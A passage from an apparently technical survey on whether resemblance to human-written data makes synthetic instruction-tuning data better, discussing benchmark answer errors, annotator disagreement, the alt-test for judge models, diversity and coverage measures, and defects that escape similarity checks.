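Wu and Khatua also trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for writing replies similar to the reference. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. They take this as a warning that progress on synthetic data may not transfer to real users. That is reasonable, but the way the reward was calculated is a simpler explanation for the flat curve than a failure to learn. It compared each generated reply with one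 person's reply. If people react to a post in a dozen different ways, even a perfect imitator will usually react differently from that person and earn a low reward.

Authentic human text is a useful standard only if the people who wrote it were doing the job the model is supposed to learn. Mocking Reddit replies are a suitable reference for a user simulator, which needs to reproduce mockery, but they would be a bad reference for an assistant's responses because a helpful answer would count as a poor match.

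### What is wrong with human data

Human data can cover a narrow range of tasks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and received 50, of which seven were on quantum field theory and two on particle physics. The organisers say that the mix partly reflects whom they knew and partly which fields produce calculations with a checkable answer. The same two factors can affect any set of commissioned tasks. Users' messages are a good guide to how often people want something, but a few hundred messages will contain little about rarer needs, as the Warsaw students show.

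When Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 50 problems, they initially marked several of its answers wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors systematically, with a team of physicists checking six sets of test questions. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions contributed by experts. The team examined 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or its reference answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in only eight.

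Questions that a strong model always fails are the most likely to be faulty, so the error rate of 86 out of 98 doesn't apply to the whole collection. But the test had 202 physics questions in total, so at least 43% of them were faulty. For a set on condensed matter physics, the team checked all 50 questions, whatever the model had answered. They repaired 29 and discarded one.

Many of the faults were omissions. One question, from another of the six sets, asked for the energy of a quantum system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. The writer presumably had one convention in mind and didn't notice that the question left it out. A student model trained on that pair would learn to treat only one answer as correct when both are defensible.

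*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a smaller check, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the problems and solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad and found a few errors. The researchers confirmed the errors by hand and hadn't seen them reported anywhere. All three sources concern hard physics, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Error rates for recipe requests are probably much lower.

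Annotators can disagree about the quality of a prompt. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gathered ten datasets in which several people had annotated the same items. In one, 13 trained annotators rated the quality of human-written and synthetic prompts from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.41, and two people's scores for the same prompt differed by 0.84 points on average. A developer who keeps only the human prompts that one annotator rates highly would therefore get a noticeably different reference set with another annotator.

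Who the annotators are also matters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States to repeat text-labelling tasks from published papers. The workers agreed with the human coders less than language models did, and they disagreed more on ambiguous texts. The models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other.

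Some of the experts who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* used AI tools on their solutions. Chandra and colleagues don't give a number, and a finished solution rarely shows how its author reached it. The same uncertainty applies to any recent collection whose writers could have used a chatbot.

This can make synthetic data look more human than it is. Suppose a share $q$ of a supposedly human reference set came from a model whose texts have the same distribution as the synthetic data. Maximum mean discrepancy, the score from an earlier section that compares average similarities, then becomes

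$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl((1-q)H + qS,\; S\bigr) = (1-q)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(H, S),$$

where $H$ is the distribution of texts that people really wrote and $S$ is the synthetic one. This is because the score is a squared distance between two averages, and the model's texts move the reference average a fraction $q$ of the way towards the synthetic one. If 30% of the reference set came from the model, the score would fall to 49% of its true value.

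Splitting the reference set into random halves doesn't expose the problem, since both halves contain the same share of model text. If the annotators used a model other than the teacher, the effect would be weaker, but Wu and Khatua's result on predictability suggests it wouldn't disappear. The simplest protection is to include some human text written before chatbots were widely available, and to ask writers what tools they used.

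### When distance from human data is an improvement

Because of these faults, people disagree about how much human data should count. Some hold that it keeps a training set close to real use. Others argue that models now outperform many of the people who write and label data, so moving away from human data may improve a dataset.

The case for using human data as the standard is strongest for instructions, because a model can't work out what people actually ask just by reasoning well. The generator in Warsaw wrote fluent, answerable questions but none about the academic calendar, the page students needed most. A quality check on each question would have missed this gap, which was revealed only by a comparison with the students' own questions.

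The case for moving away from human answers as the standard is strongest for checkable responses. Suppose 10% of the experts' reference answers are wrong. A model that never made a mistake would match only 90% of them, and a model that matched 95% must reproduce at least half of the experts' mistakes. Past a certain point, filtering responses for resemblance to human answers therefore selects for errors.

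But distance doesn't show which side is right. Astra's disagreements with the experts looked like model errors until the experts reworked their solutions, but Ansari and colleagues also found 19 cases across their six sets in which the model was wrong. To find out which side is wrong, someone has to repeat the calculation, run the code, or bring in another expert who hasn't been told which answer came from the model. The pairs where model and human disagree are worth reviewers' time because each contains either a mistake or a question with more than one answer.

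Advice, essays and most conversation can't be checked by repeating a calculation. There is also less evidence that models outperform annotators on these tasks. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) points out that the studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers mostly used labelling tasks, and seldom required writing or complex judgements. Those results are weak evidence about whether models also write better than crowd workers.

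The argument for an anchor also has a weakness, because logs record what people asked of the system they had. Someone who has learned that a search box works best with two words will type two words, and someone who once got a useless answer about tax may never ask about tax again. A developer who wants the next model to handle such requests has to add them with little evidence from the logs.

The present evidence suggests that one view mostly applies to instructions and the other to responses. Messages people typed are the better standard for the topics and wording of instructions. Human answers should be the standard for responses only after somebody has checked them.

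### A formal test for replacing annotators

Checking responses at scale usually means using a judge model, which raises the question of whether replacing human annotators with a model is justified. Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and the model to annotate the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

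The idea is to leave out one person at a time and see whether the model or that person is closer to everyone else. For numerical ratings from $m$ people, the model's score on item $x_i$ with person $j$ left out is

$$S(f, x_i, j) = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\bigl(f(x_i) - h_k(x_i)\bigr)^2},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's rating and $h_k(x_i)$ is person $k$'s. Person $j$ gets a score in the same way, and the higher score wins.

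For example, three people rate a prompt 4, 4 and 2, and the model rates it 4. If we leave out the person who gave a 2, the model matches the other two exactly and wins. If we leave out someone who gave a 4, the model and that person are equally close to the remaining ratings, and the tie counts for both.

Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the model. The model beats person $j$ if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis

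$$\rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for models being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer on 30, person $j$ is closer on 20, and they tie on 50. Then $\rho_j^f = 0.8$ and $\rho_j^h = 0.7$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the test statistic is about −3.6, and the model clearly beats this person. If the model were closer on 20 and the person on 30, the statistic would be about −0.7, which is too weak to count as a win. The researcher repeats the test for each person, corrects for the number of tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the people.

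The results varied a lot between tasks. On the dataset of prompt ratings, GPT-4o-mini beat 12 of the 13 annotators and GPT-4o beat nine, while the other four models failed. None of the six passed when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations. The results also depended on the amount of data: with random samples of three annotators and 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini beat 48% of the annotators on average, just short of the threshold.

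The result also depends on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they examined failed on almost every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05 and passed on almost all of them when it was above 0.3. A researcher who picks $\varepsilon$ after seeing the results can therefore get nearly any answer.

The original test requires the same people to annotate every item, which rules it out for many crowdsourced datasets. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human annotations for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale with a maximum of 1, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the model included has to stay above 0.56 by a statistically significant margin.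 Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. So even in late 2026, a developer can't assume that a judge model is a fair substitute for people on a new task.

Both tests mainly suit labels and ratings, such as judgments about which prompts to keep. The alt-test can also compare written text, but it then needs a similarity score. Calderon and colleagues included one writing task, short descriptions of abstract shapes, and used embeddings to measure similarity. Embeddings would be little help in judging whether a response contains the right dose.

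A more basic limit is that the alt-test uses the other annotators as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model by this measure always gives the majority's label or the average rating. Suppose three physicists approve a solution that is wrong by a factor of two. A model that marks it wrong loses to all three on that item, while a model that approves it ties. The test can justify using a model in place of annotators, but it can't show that the model is right about an item they all got wrong.

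Calderon and colleagues offer a variation of their test for cases where one expert is more reliable than the rest. The expert labels a small sample, and the test measures whether the model or a non-expert comes closer to those labels. This would let a developer show that a model is a better reviewer than the crowd workers it replaces. The expert's labels need checking first, because the test would penalize a model for being right where the expert was wrong.

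## Does resembling human data make for a better training set?

Using real people's requests seems to make a training set better, but there is little evidence that resemblance to human data helps in general. Studies have found several measurable properties of a dataset that predict how well a student model performs, but none of these studies measured closeness to human data.

### What a fair test holds fixed

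The direct test is to train copies of the same base model on the same number of pairs from each dataset, then compare them on tasks that people wrote. A comparison of human and synthetic instructions alone should also have the same teacher model write all the responses.

The choice of teacher can easily outweigh everything else. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had six models answer the same 10,000 Magpie instructions, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each set of answers. They measured how much of the gap between the base model and Meta's own instruction-tuned version each student closed:

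$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{Meta's version} - \text{base}} \times 100.$$

If the base model scores 20 on a test, Meta's version scores 60 and the student scores 30, the student has recovered 25% of the gap. On tests of instruction following, students trained on GPT-4o's answers recovered 30.3% of the gap, while those trained on Llama-3.1-405B's answers recovered 4.9%. A dataset of human instructions answered by GPT-4o could therefore appear several times as good as one of synthetic instructions answered by Llama, even if the human instructions were no better than the synthetic ones.

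### Real requests against generated ones

Ma and colleagues ran the best direct test of instructions. They paired messages that people had typed to chatbots with new responses, using Llama-3.1-405B for one version of the dataset and Gemma-2-27B for another. They then trained four base models on each version and compared them with the same base models trained on Magpie, a dataset in which a model wrote both the instructions and the responses.

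The test was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with a follow-up to each. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama responses | Human instructions, Gemma responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

With Llama's responses, the human instructions did better for three of the four base models. But the human-instruction sets were also larger, with about 450,000 pairs against 300,000 in this Magpie set, and the Magpie responses came from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-70B. When Ma and colleagues cut their set to 300,000 pairs, its lead on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.42 to 0.14.

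Two further comparisons matched both the size and the teacher, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the student.

| Teacher | Pairs in each set | Magpie's instructions | Human instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

These comparisons are much better evidence, because the main remaining difference is who wrote the instructions. They still aren't perfectly matched, because Ma and colleagues reduced their own sets by keeping the pairs that a judge model scored highest. For the smaller comparison, they compared about the best ninth of the human-instruction pairs with a whole Magpie set. This selection probably had little effect. Keeping the best 200,000 Gemma pairs raised the student's score only from 6.40 to 6.50, although using less data may have offset some of the benefit.

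The number of test questions is a bigger concern. Ma and colleagues report standard deviations of around 0.1, but these come from answering the same 80 questions five times, so they don't measure how much the result would change with 80 different questions. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average difference is then $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$, so chance could easily produce a lead of 0.14 but would be unlikely to produce one of 0.59. Retraining each model with a different random seed would add more variation.

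MT-Bench may also suit the human instructions. Some of the same researchers created both MT-Bench and the collection of chatbot messages that Ma and colleagues used. If the test questions resemble those messages, training on them would prepare a model well for MT-Bench, but perhaps less well for other tests. A second test from an unrelated source would help, as would a judge other than GPT-4.

OLMo is the exception among the four base models. With human instructions and Llama's responses, it did better on the first questions (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the follow-ups (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that Magpie's set included conversations with several turns, while theirs had only single exchanges. That is a reasonable explanation for the low follow-up score but an incomplete one, because the other three base models did better on the follow-ups when trained on the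 single exchanges.

The same team also machine-translated the human instructions into Japanese and had the two teachers answer them. All five base models tested did better with this data than with a Japanese dataset that GPT-4 wrote. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 5.64 with Gemma's responses and 3.85 with the GPT-4 dataset. This comparison is less fair, since the translated set was almost nine times as large and had a different teacher. Still, the requests can evidently be useful without a real user's exact wording, since nobody had typed those Japanese sentences.

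Ma and colleagues' results therefore support using real requests when they are available. They don't show which feature of the requests helped, because people's messages may have differed from Magpie's in topic, difficulty, wording or proportions, and the comparison didn't test these differences separately.

### When the winner depends on the test

In an older study, *Under the Surface* (2024), Das, de Langis and colleagues compared entirely human datasets with entirely synthetic ones. They first labelled errors by hand in 800 pairs, 200 from each of four synthetic datasets. In one pair, the instruction asked whether the events in a text could happen, according to common sense. The text was "The Keys were sitting on top of the car while we went swimming", and the model wrongly answered "No". Errors were more common in questions with a definite answer than in open-ended ones.

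They then trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of two human datasets and two synthetic ones, repeating this with three random samples. They tested the resulting models on FLAN's older language tasks and on the more open-ended requests in Instructions in the Wild. The table gives each model's ROUGE score and cosine similarity against the reference answers.

| Training data | Source | FLAN: ROUGE, cosine | Instructions in the Wild: ROUGE, cosine |
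| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | Human | 0.139, 0.339 | 0.085, 0.424 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Human | 0.081, 0.229 | 0.048, 0.281 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Model | 0.121, 0.304 | 0.191, 0.638 |
| Self-Instruct | Model | 0.051, 0.132 | 0.069, 0.244 |

Das and colleagues write that both human datasets scored higher than both synthetic ones, but their table contradicts this. Cleaned Alpaca, which is synthetic, scored higher than the human-written Super-Natural Instructions on both tests. On FLAN, Dolly scored highest and Cleaned Alpaca came second. On Instructions in the Wild, Cleaned Alpaca scored highest by a wide margin.

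The response style may explain much of this. Both scores measure how close a student's answer is to a reference answer, so a student scores higher if it has learned to write answers of the same length and form. Many FLAN tasks call for a word or short phrase, so a detailed, correct answer would get a low score. The datasets also differed in both instructions and responses, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

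### Responses that are easy for the student

There is some evidence that human-written responses make worse training data than synthetic ones. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) compared models trained on answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 with the same models trained on human-written answers to the same questions. The models trained on synthetic answers consistently did better.

The paper's explanation is that a student learns more easily from familiar text. Familiarity is usually measured by perplexity (mathematically related to the t-SNE setting of the same name), which here measures how hard a text is for the student to predict. It equals $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the average log probability of the response's tokens, the score that Wu and Khatua calculated for Reddit replies. If the student gave every token a probability of 1/4, for example, the perplexity would be 4. The model-written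 answers had much lower perplexity than the human ones, even when a model from a different family wrote them.

Familiarity isn't the only possible reason, since GPT-4's answers may also have been more detailed or more often correct. Perplexity alone can't separate these explanations, and it can be misleading for individual answers. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a good response can have a very high perplexity because its wording is unusual, even though the student might well have given the same answer in other words. It proposes comparing a candidate response with answers sampled from the student, and counting the response as familiar if the meanings are similar.

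Either way, choosing the responses most familiar to the student model would usually move a dataset away from human text, so a developer who filtered for human-like responses would tend to select less familiar ones. Low perplexity can't be the only goal, because a student model could assign very low perplexity to "Yes" as an answer to every question.

### Do measured properties predict the result?

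If some property of a dataset predicted how well the student model would do, developers could measure it and skip many training runs. Kim and colleagues looked for such properties with their benchmark, AgoraBench. Six models generated data for mathematics, code and instruction following. In each area, they wrote new instruction-response pairs, answered existing instructions and improved existing pairs, for a total of nine settings.

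The models that solved problems best didn't reliably produce the best training data. When the models wrote new coding problems, training on data from the small Llama-3.1-8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, compared with 23.4% for data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the data itself. They had models score the difficulty of the instructions and the quality of the responses, and calculated the responses' perplexity and the average similarity of the texts within each dataset. None of these measures compares the data with human data.

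Kim and colleagues used PCA to reduce the measurements to five components, which capture 93.4% of the variation in the measurements. They report this figure as the share of variation in students' gains that the components explain, which seems to be a misreading of their own analysis. When they used the components to predict the gains, the components explained only 32.5% of the variation. If that fit used all 54 results, from six generators in nine settings, the standard adjustment for five predictors lowers the figure to about 25%. The measured properties were therefore of some use, but most of the difference between good and bad training data came from something else.

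Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) report a more impressive correlation in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 pairs from the same pool, trained Llama-3-8B on each, and tested 11 existing diversity measures. Each measure tended to give higher scores to datasets selected by a similar rule. For example, duplicates barely affected the sum of all distances between texts, because that sum depended mostly on how far apart the most distant texts were.

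Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up a novelty score for each text:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $\text{rank}_i(j)$ is 1 for the nearest text to $x_i$, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. The factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is larger where the pool is crowded, so it gives more weight to small distances, such as those between two mathematics problems that have similar embeddings but require different methods. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much rank and crowding matter.

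Suppose a text has three others at distances 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ and the crowding factor ignored, its novelty is $0.1 + 0.8/2 + 0.9/3 = 0.8$. Moving the nearest text to a distance of 0.5 would raise this novelty by 50%, to 1.2, but would raise the plain sum of the distances by only 22%.

NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' results on MT-Bench and a similar test. Its true predictive power is probably lower. Some of the 53 datasets contained many duplicates, and one had only 100 different pairs. Almost any sensible measure should rank such datasets near the bottom. Yang and colleagues also designed NovelSum after studying where older measures went wrong on these datasets, so they aren't an independent test of it. Repeating the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets showed that the result isn't specific to one student, but the data was selected with the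 same methods.

NovelSum measures diversity, adjusted for how texts are distributed in the pool. It would give a high score to a varied set of requests that nobody would ever make, if the pool contained them.

The property closest to coverage of a reference set appears in Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. They drew 36 subsets of 20,000 pairs from a pool of 2 million and trained a model on each. They then fitted its loss $L$, a measure of how badly it predicted held-out responses, to the equation

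$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log D + \beta_2 \log C.$$

To calculate coverage, $C$, the researchers divided a t-SNE map into a 500 by 500 grid and counted the cells that contained more than one of the subset's instructions. $D$ is "information depth", which is roughly how much a model has to learn from an example. To estimate it, they multiplied the number of skills the example required by how much earlier training had reduced the loss per token on that example. They then ranked each example against others in the same part of the map, so that creative writing wouldn't automatically count as deeper than mathematics.

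Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in loss, but the held-out examples came from the same pool as the training data. A subset that covered more of the pool also covered more of the test set, so coverage was likely to help. The pool was a general collection of instructions, and nobody measured how closely it resembled what people ask. The result therefore supports only the claim that it helps to cover the kinds of prompts the student will receive. If those prompts will come from real users, a human reference set is the natural thing to cover, but this experiment didn't test whether covering one helps.

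The grid is also a rough measure, because a topic's area on a t-SNE map depends partly on how many texts it has. One subset could therefore occupy more cells than another without covering more kinds of request. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the map may have affected their estimates.

*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues at IBM, 2026) reports a similar pattern within a single dataset, MetaMathQA, a training set of about 400,000 mathematics problems. The researchers took embeddings from the student model itself, reduced them to three dimensions and divided the space into regions. The number of training examples in a region had a correlation of 0.813 with the student's accuracy on test problems from that region.

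This measures local density and, again, involves no comparison with human data. The correlation could arise because more practice on a type of problem makes the student better at it, or because the easiest types of problem are also the most common in the dataset. Adding examples to the sparse regions can distinguish between these explanations, which the correlation alone can't do.

### Changing the property on purpose

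The same difficulty applies to comparisons between datasets. Suppose a strong teacher writes more human-like requests than a weak one and also gives better answers. Across datasets from both teachers, human-likeness would correlate with the students' results even if it had no effect on those results. To show an effect, researchers have to change human-likeness and keep the other properties fixed.

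Jayaraman and colleagues came fairly close. In sparse regions, they picked two existing problems, averaged their embeddings, and had the student model turn the average back into rough text. A larger model then turned that text into a proper problem with a solution. For comparison, they also generated problems from single examples chosen at random. They trained three models on 500, 1,000 or 4,500 new problems and tested them on two sets of mathematics questions.

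The targeted data did better than the random data in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B trained on 500 problems, which scored 62.0% on grade-school mathematics with targeted data and 35.4% with random data. With 4,500 problems, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points (74.6% against 72.3%). This supports the idea that filling gaps helps. But the targeted method also combined two problems, while the random method started from one, and combining problems might produce better training data wherever they come from. Jayaraman and colleagues could have checked this by also combining random pairs.

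Wu and colleagues used their measures to select data, dividing the map into as many cells as there are pairs to select and taking the deepest example from each. On mathematics, a model trained on 100,000 pairs selected this way solved 64.9% of the test problems, compared with 58.6% for a model trained on the same number of randomly selected pairs. The method increases both coverage and depth, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

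A random sample reproduces the pool's proportions most faithfully. Wu and colleagues did better than random selection by taking one example from each cell, which gives rare kinds of problem more space than they have in the pool. Yang and colleagues also report that choosing data to maximise NovelSum beat existing selection methods. If the same holds for human reference sets, a training set that covers them evenly could be better than one that copies their proportions. For example, even if half of all users want help with email, half of a student model's training examples probably don't need to be about email.

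The clearest experiment on diversity is by Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro*. They took 117,000 instructions and had one model write all the responses. They then built datasets of equal size that differed in the diversity of their topics, descriptive tags or tokens, in either the instructions or the responses. A judge model compared each model trained on these datasets with one trained on 10,000 random pairs, and a score of 50 means it rated the two equal. The table shows the estimated change in score from the least to the most diverse dataset of 10,000 pairs.

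| What varied | In the instructions | In the responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 |

More varied tokens helped in the responses but hurt in the instructions, so diversity doesn't always improve a dataset. Response length could have explained the benefit, because the average length had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' scores. Li and colleagues tested this by building datasets whose responses were all about 500 tokens long. The benefit of varied tokens remained, so length is unlikely to explain it.

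It is still unclear what the experiment measured. When Li and colleagues varied whole words instead of tokens, the relationship with performance was no longer clear, which is odd if a richer vocabulary helps. The judge was also the model that had written the training responses. Because it wrote them for every dataset, this alone shouldn't favour any one of them, but the judge could still rate students higher if they had picked up more of its habits. However, its verdicts differed from GPT-4 Turbo's in only 8% of cases.

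The evidence on correctness is more direct. Das and colleagues corrupted half of the responses in three datasets by changing "True" to "False", replacing numbers, or having GPT-4 alter the meaning. Llama 2 did worse when trained on the corrupted version of Super-Natural Instructions than on the original. Comparing only the instructions would not have revealed the change.

None of these experiments varied closeness to human data, though doing so wouldn't be especially hard. A researcher could start with 100,000 synthetic pairs from a single teacher and select several subsets of 10,000 that differ in their coverage of a human reference set but have about the same response length, difficulty and judged quality. They could then train the same base model on each subset with several random seeds, and test the resulting models on human requests from a different source. If the results improved with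 coverage, that would support using closeness to human requests as a measure of training value. The test would be worth repeating with fidelity in place of coverage, because the two could easily give different results.

### Comparing how a model learns each example

Another way to compare human and synthetic data is to track how a model learns from each. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, 2026) did this for four tasks: rating film reviews on a five-point scale, recognising emotions in tweets, labelling parts of speech, and identifying the grammatical structure of sentences. They had several open models write labelled examples for each task, then trained small language models on the human and synthetic data.

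At $T$ points during training, they recorded the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to the correct label of each training example. The average is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - \gamma)^2}.$$

A third measure, correctness, is the share of those points at which the model chose the label given in the dataset. If there are two labels and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, confidence is 0.6, variability is about 0.19 and correctness is 0.75. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. A mislabelled example will often look hard because the model is scored against the wrong label.

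Some synthetic datasets of film reviews closely resembled the human one by these measures. Llama's reviews were among the closest, although synthetic reviews tended to be easier to learn overall. Changing the prompt made no consistent difference, even when Lago and colleagues asked for ambiguous examples. The synthetic data for grammatical structure was very different from the human data and contained almost no easy examples, probably because the models often got the structure wrong.

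Looking similar didn't make the data equally useful. The table shows percentage scores on human-labelled tests after training on each full dataset. Dashes mark data that was too badly formatted to use.

| Test | Human data | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 58.1 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| Emotions | 59.0 | 38.6 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
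| Parts of speech | 93.0 | — | 71.9 | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 93.2 | — | — | 8.5 | 24.9 |

Llama's film reviews closely matched the pattern of the human ones, yet training on them gave an accuracy of 40.7%, compared with 58.1% for the human data. The human data also gave better results on reviews from Yelp, a different source, with an accuracy of 57.1% compared with between 37.6% and 44.1% for the synthetic sets. This suggests that the shared source and labelling habits of the human training set and the film review test are not the only reason for the gap.

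Lago and colleagues then trained on only a third of each dataset. With the human film reviews, the third with the highest confidence gave 56.5% accuracy, slightly better than a random third, at 54.2%. With Gemma's reviews, choosing by confidence lowered accuracy from 38.7% to 19.9%. Choosing by correctness worked better. The third of Gemma's reviews with the highest correctness gave 42.4%, more than the whole dataset did. On emotions, choosing by correctness raised Qwen's score from 40.8% for the full dataset to 49.0%, but on film reviews it lowered Qwen's score from 40.4% to 35.5%.

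The individual numbers may be unreliable because several training runs seem to have failed. Training on a random third of Olmo's reviews and training on the most confident third of Llama's both gave exactly 17.6% on film reviews and 20.0% on Yelp. A model that always gave the same rating would produce results like these. Gemma's 19.9% is close enough to suggest a similar problem, so it may reflect unstable training more than the effect of easy examples.

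The gains from selecting examples by correctness also don't show that making synthetic data more like human data helps. Examples that a model usually gets right are less likely to be mislabeled, so this rule probably worked by removing errors. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to instruction tuning, where there is rarely a single correct label and the student models are much larger.

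## Which defects can pass every comparison?

A dataset can overlap human data on an embedding map, score well on every similarity measure and pass a hand review, and still harm a model trained on it. A defect can escape these checks for four main reasons. It may be too rare to turn up in a sample, or so thinly spread that no single example looks wrong. The judge model may make the same mistakes as the generator, or the defect may not be part of the text's meaning.

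| Why the defect escapes | Example | What could catch it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too rare for the sample | A wrong dose for one drug | Targeted search of the whole dataset | Someone has to suspect the fault |
| Spread thinly over all examples | The same answer format everywhere | Counts of tokens and formats | The difference may be harmless |
| Shared by the data and the judge | A myth that both models learned | Fact checking, or an independent judge | Many answers have no reference, and judges from different developers share some weaknesses |
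| Absent from the text's meaning | A liking for cats passed on through numbers | Tests of the trained model | The result depends on the training recipe and the questions |

### Faults too rare for the sample

Hand review of a sample usually misses rare faults. Whether such a fault matters depends on which topics it affects. Suppose 700 of 700,000 pairs give a wrong dose. If the 700 pairs are about hundreds of different drugs, correct pairs about the same drugs may outweigh them. If they are all about one drug that no other pair mentions, the student model is trained only on the wrong dose for that drug.

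Targeted search avoids the sampling problem because it covers every example. A program can check all 700,000 responses for phrases like "As an AI language model", unfilled placeholders such as "[your name]", or text that stops mid-sentence. People then read only the matches.

Someone has to suspect a fault before they can search for it. A wrong dose doesn't come with a telltale phrase, so they have to search for the drug's name, and a person who knows the right dose has to read the results. Simple rules also catch good examples. *WizardLM*'s filter for short replies containing "sorry", for example, could remove a request for a one-line apology to a neighbour.

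Once a reviewer has found one faulty example, they can look for others among its nearest neighbours in embedding space. This works if the fault is tied to a topic, such as one drug, but works badly if the fault is a wrong number or a missing "not", because such errors barely change the embedding.

### A format repeated everywhere

One answer in a question-and-answer format is harmless, but a million of them might teach a model to expect that format everywhere. *Unveiling the Flaws* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of defect in question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from web pages, books and other texts. It compared the pairs with a set of web pages, books, research papers and code.

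Chen and colleagues took 2,000 texts from each source, embedded them with their own 2-billion-parameter model, and drew a t-SNE map. The two sources overlapped in places, but each also had large areas to itself. Token counts showed what the difference was, which the map didn't. The tokens that stood out in the synthetic text included "question", "answer" and "summary". The researchers plotted the counts as a smooth curve over the tokens' ID numbers, which is an awkward choice because the numbers are arbitrary. A list of words ranked by how much more often they appear in the synthetic text would be easier to read.

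Neither the map nor the word counts can show whether the synthetic data differs because a model wrote it or because it consists of questions and answers. Human-written exam papers and help forums would also contain "question" and "answer" far more often than novels or code do, and they might well form their own areas on the map. Human-written question-and-answer pairs would have been a fairer comparison.

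Chen and colleagues then tested the effect on training by continuing to pretrain their model on 300 billion tokens, of which 2%, or 6 billion, were synthetic. They tuned the resulting model for chat and compared it with a chat-tuned version of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and FollowBench, which tests whether models follow instructions with constraints. FollowBench's stricter score counts an answer only if it meets every constraint.

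| Model | MMLU, before chat tuning | FollowBench, stricter score, after chat tuning | MT-Bench, after chat tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 38.1 | 27.6 | 5.45 |
| With synthetic text | 47.3 | 24.0 | 5.39 |
| With synthetic text, then 300 billion tokens without it | 45.8 | 25.2 | 5.43 |
| With synthetic text, then "unlearning" | 47.5 | 27.9 | 5.85 |

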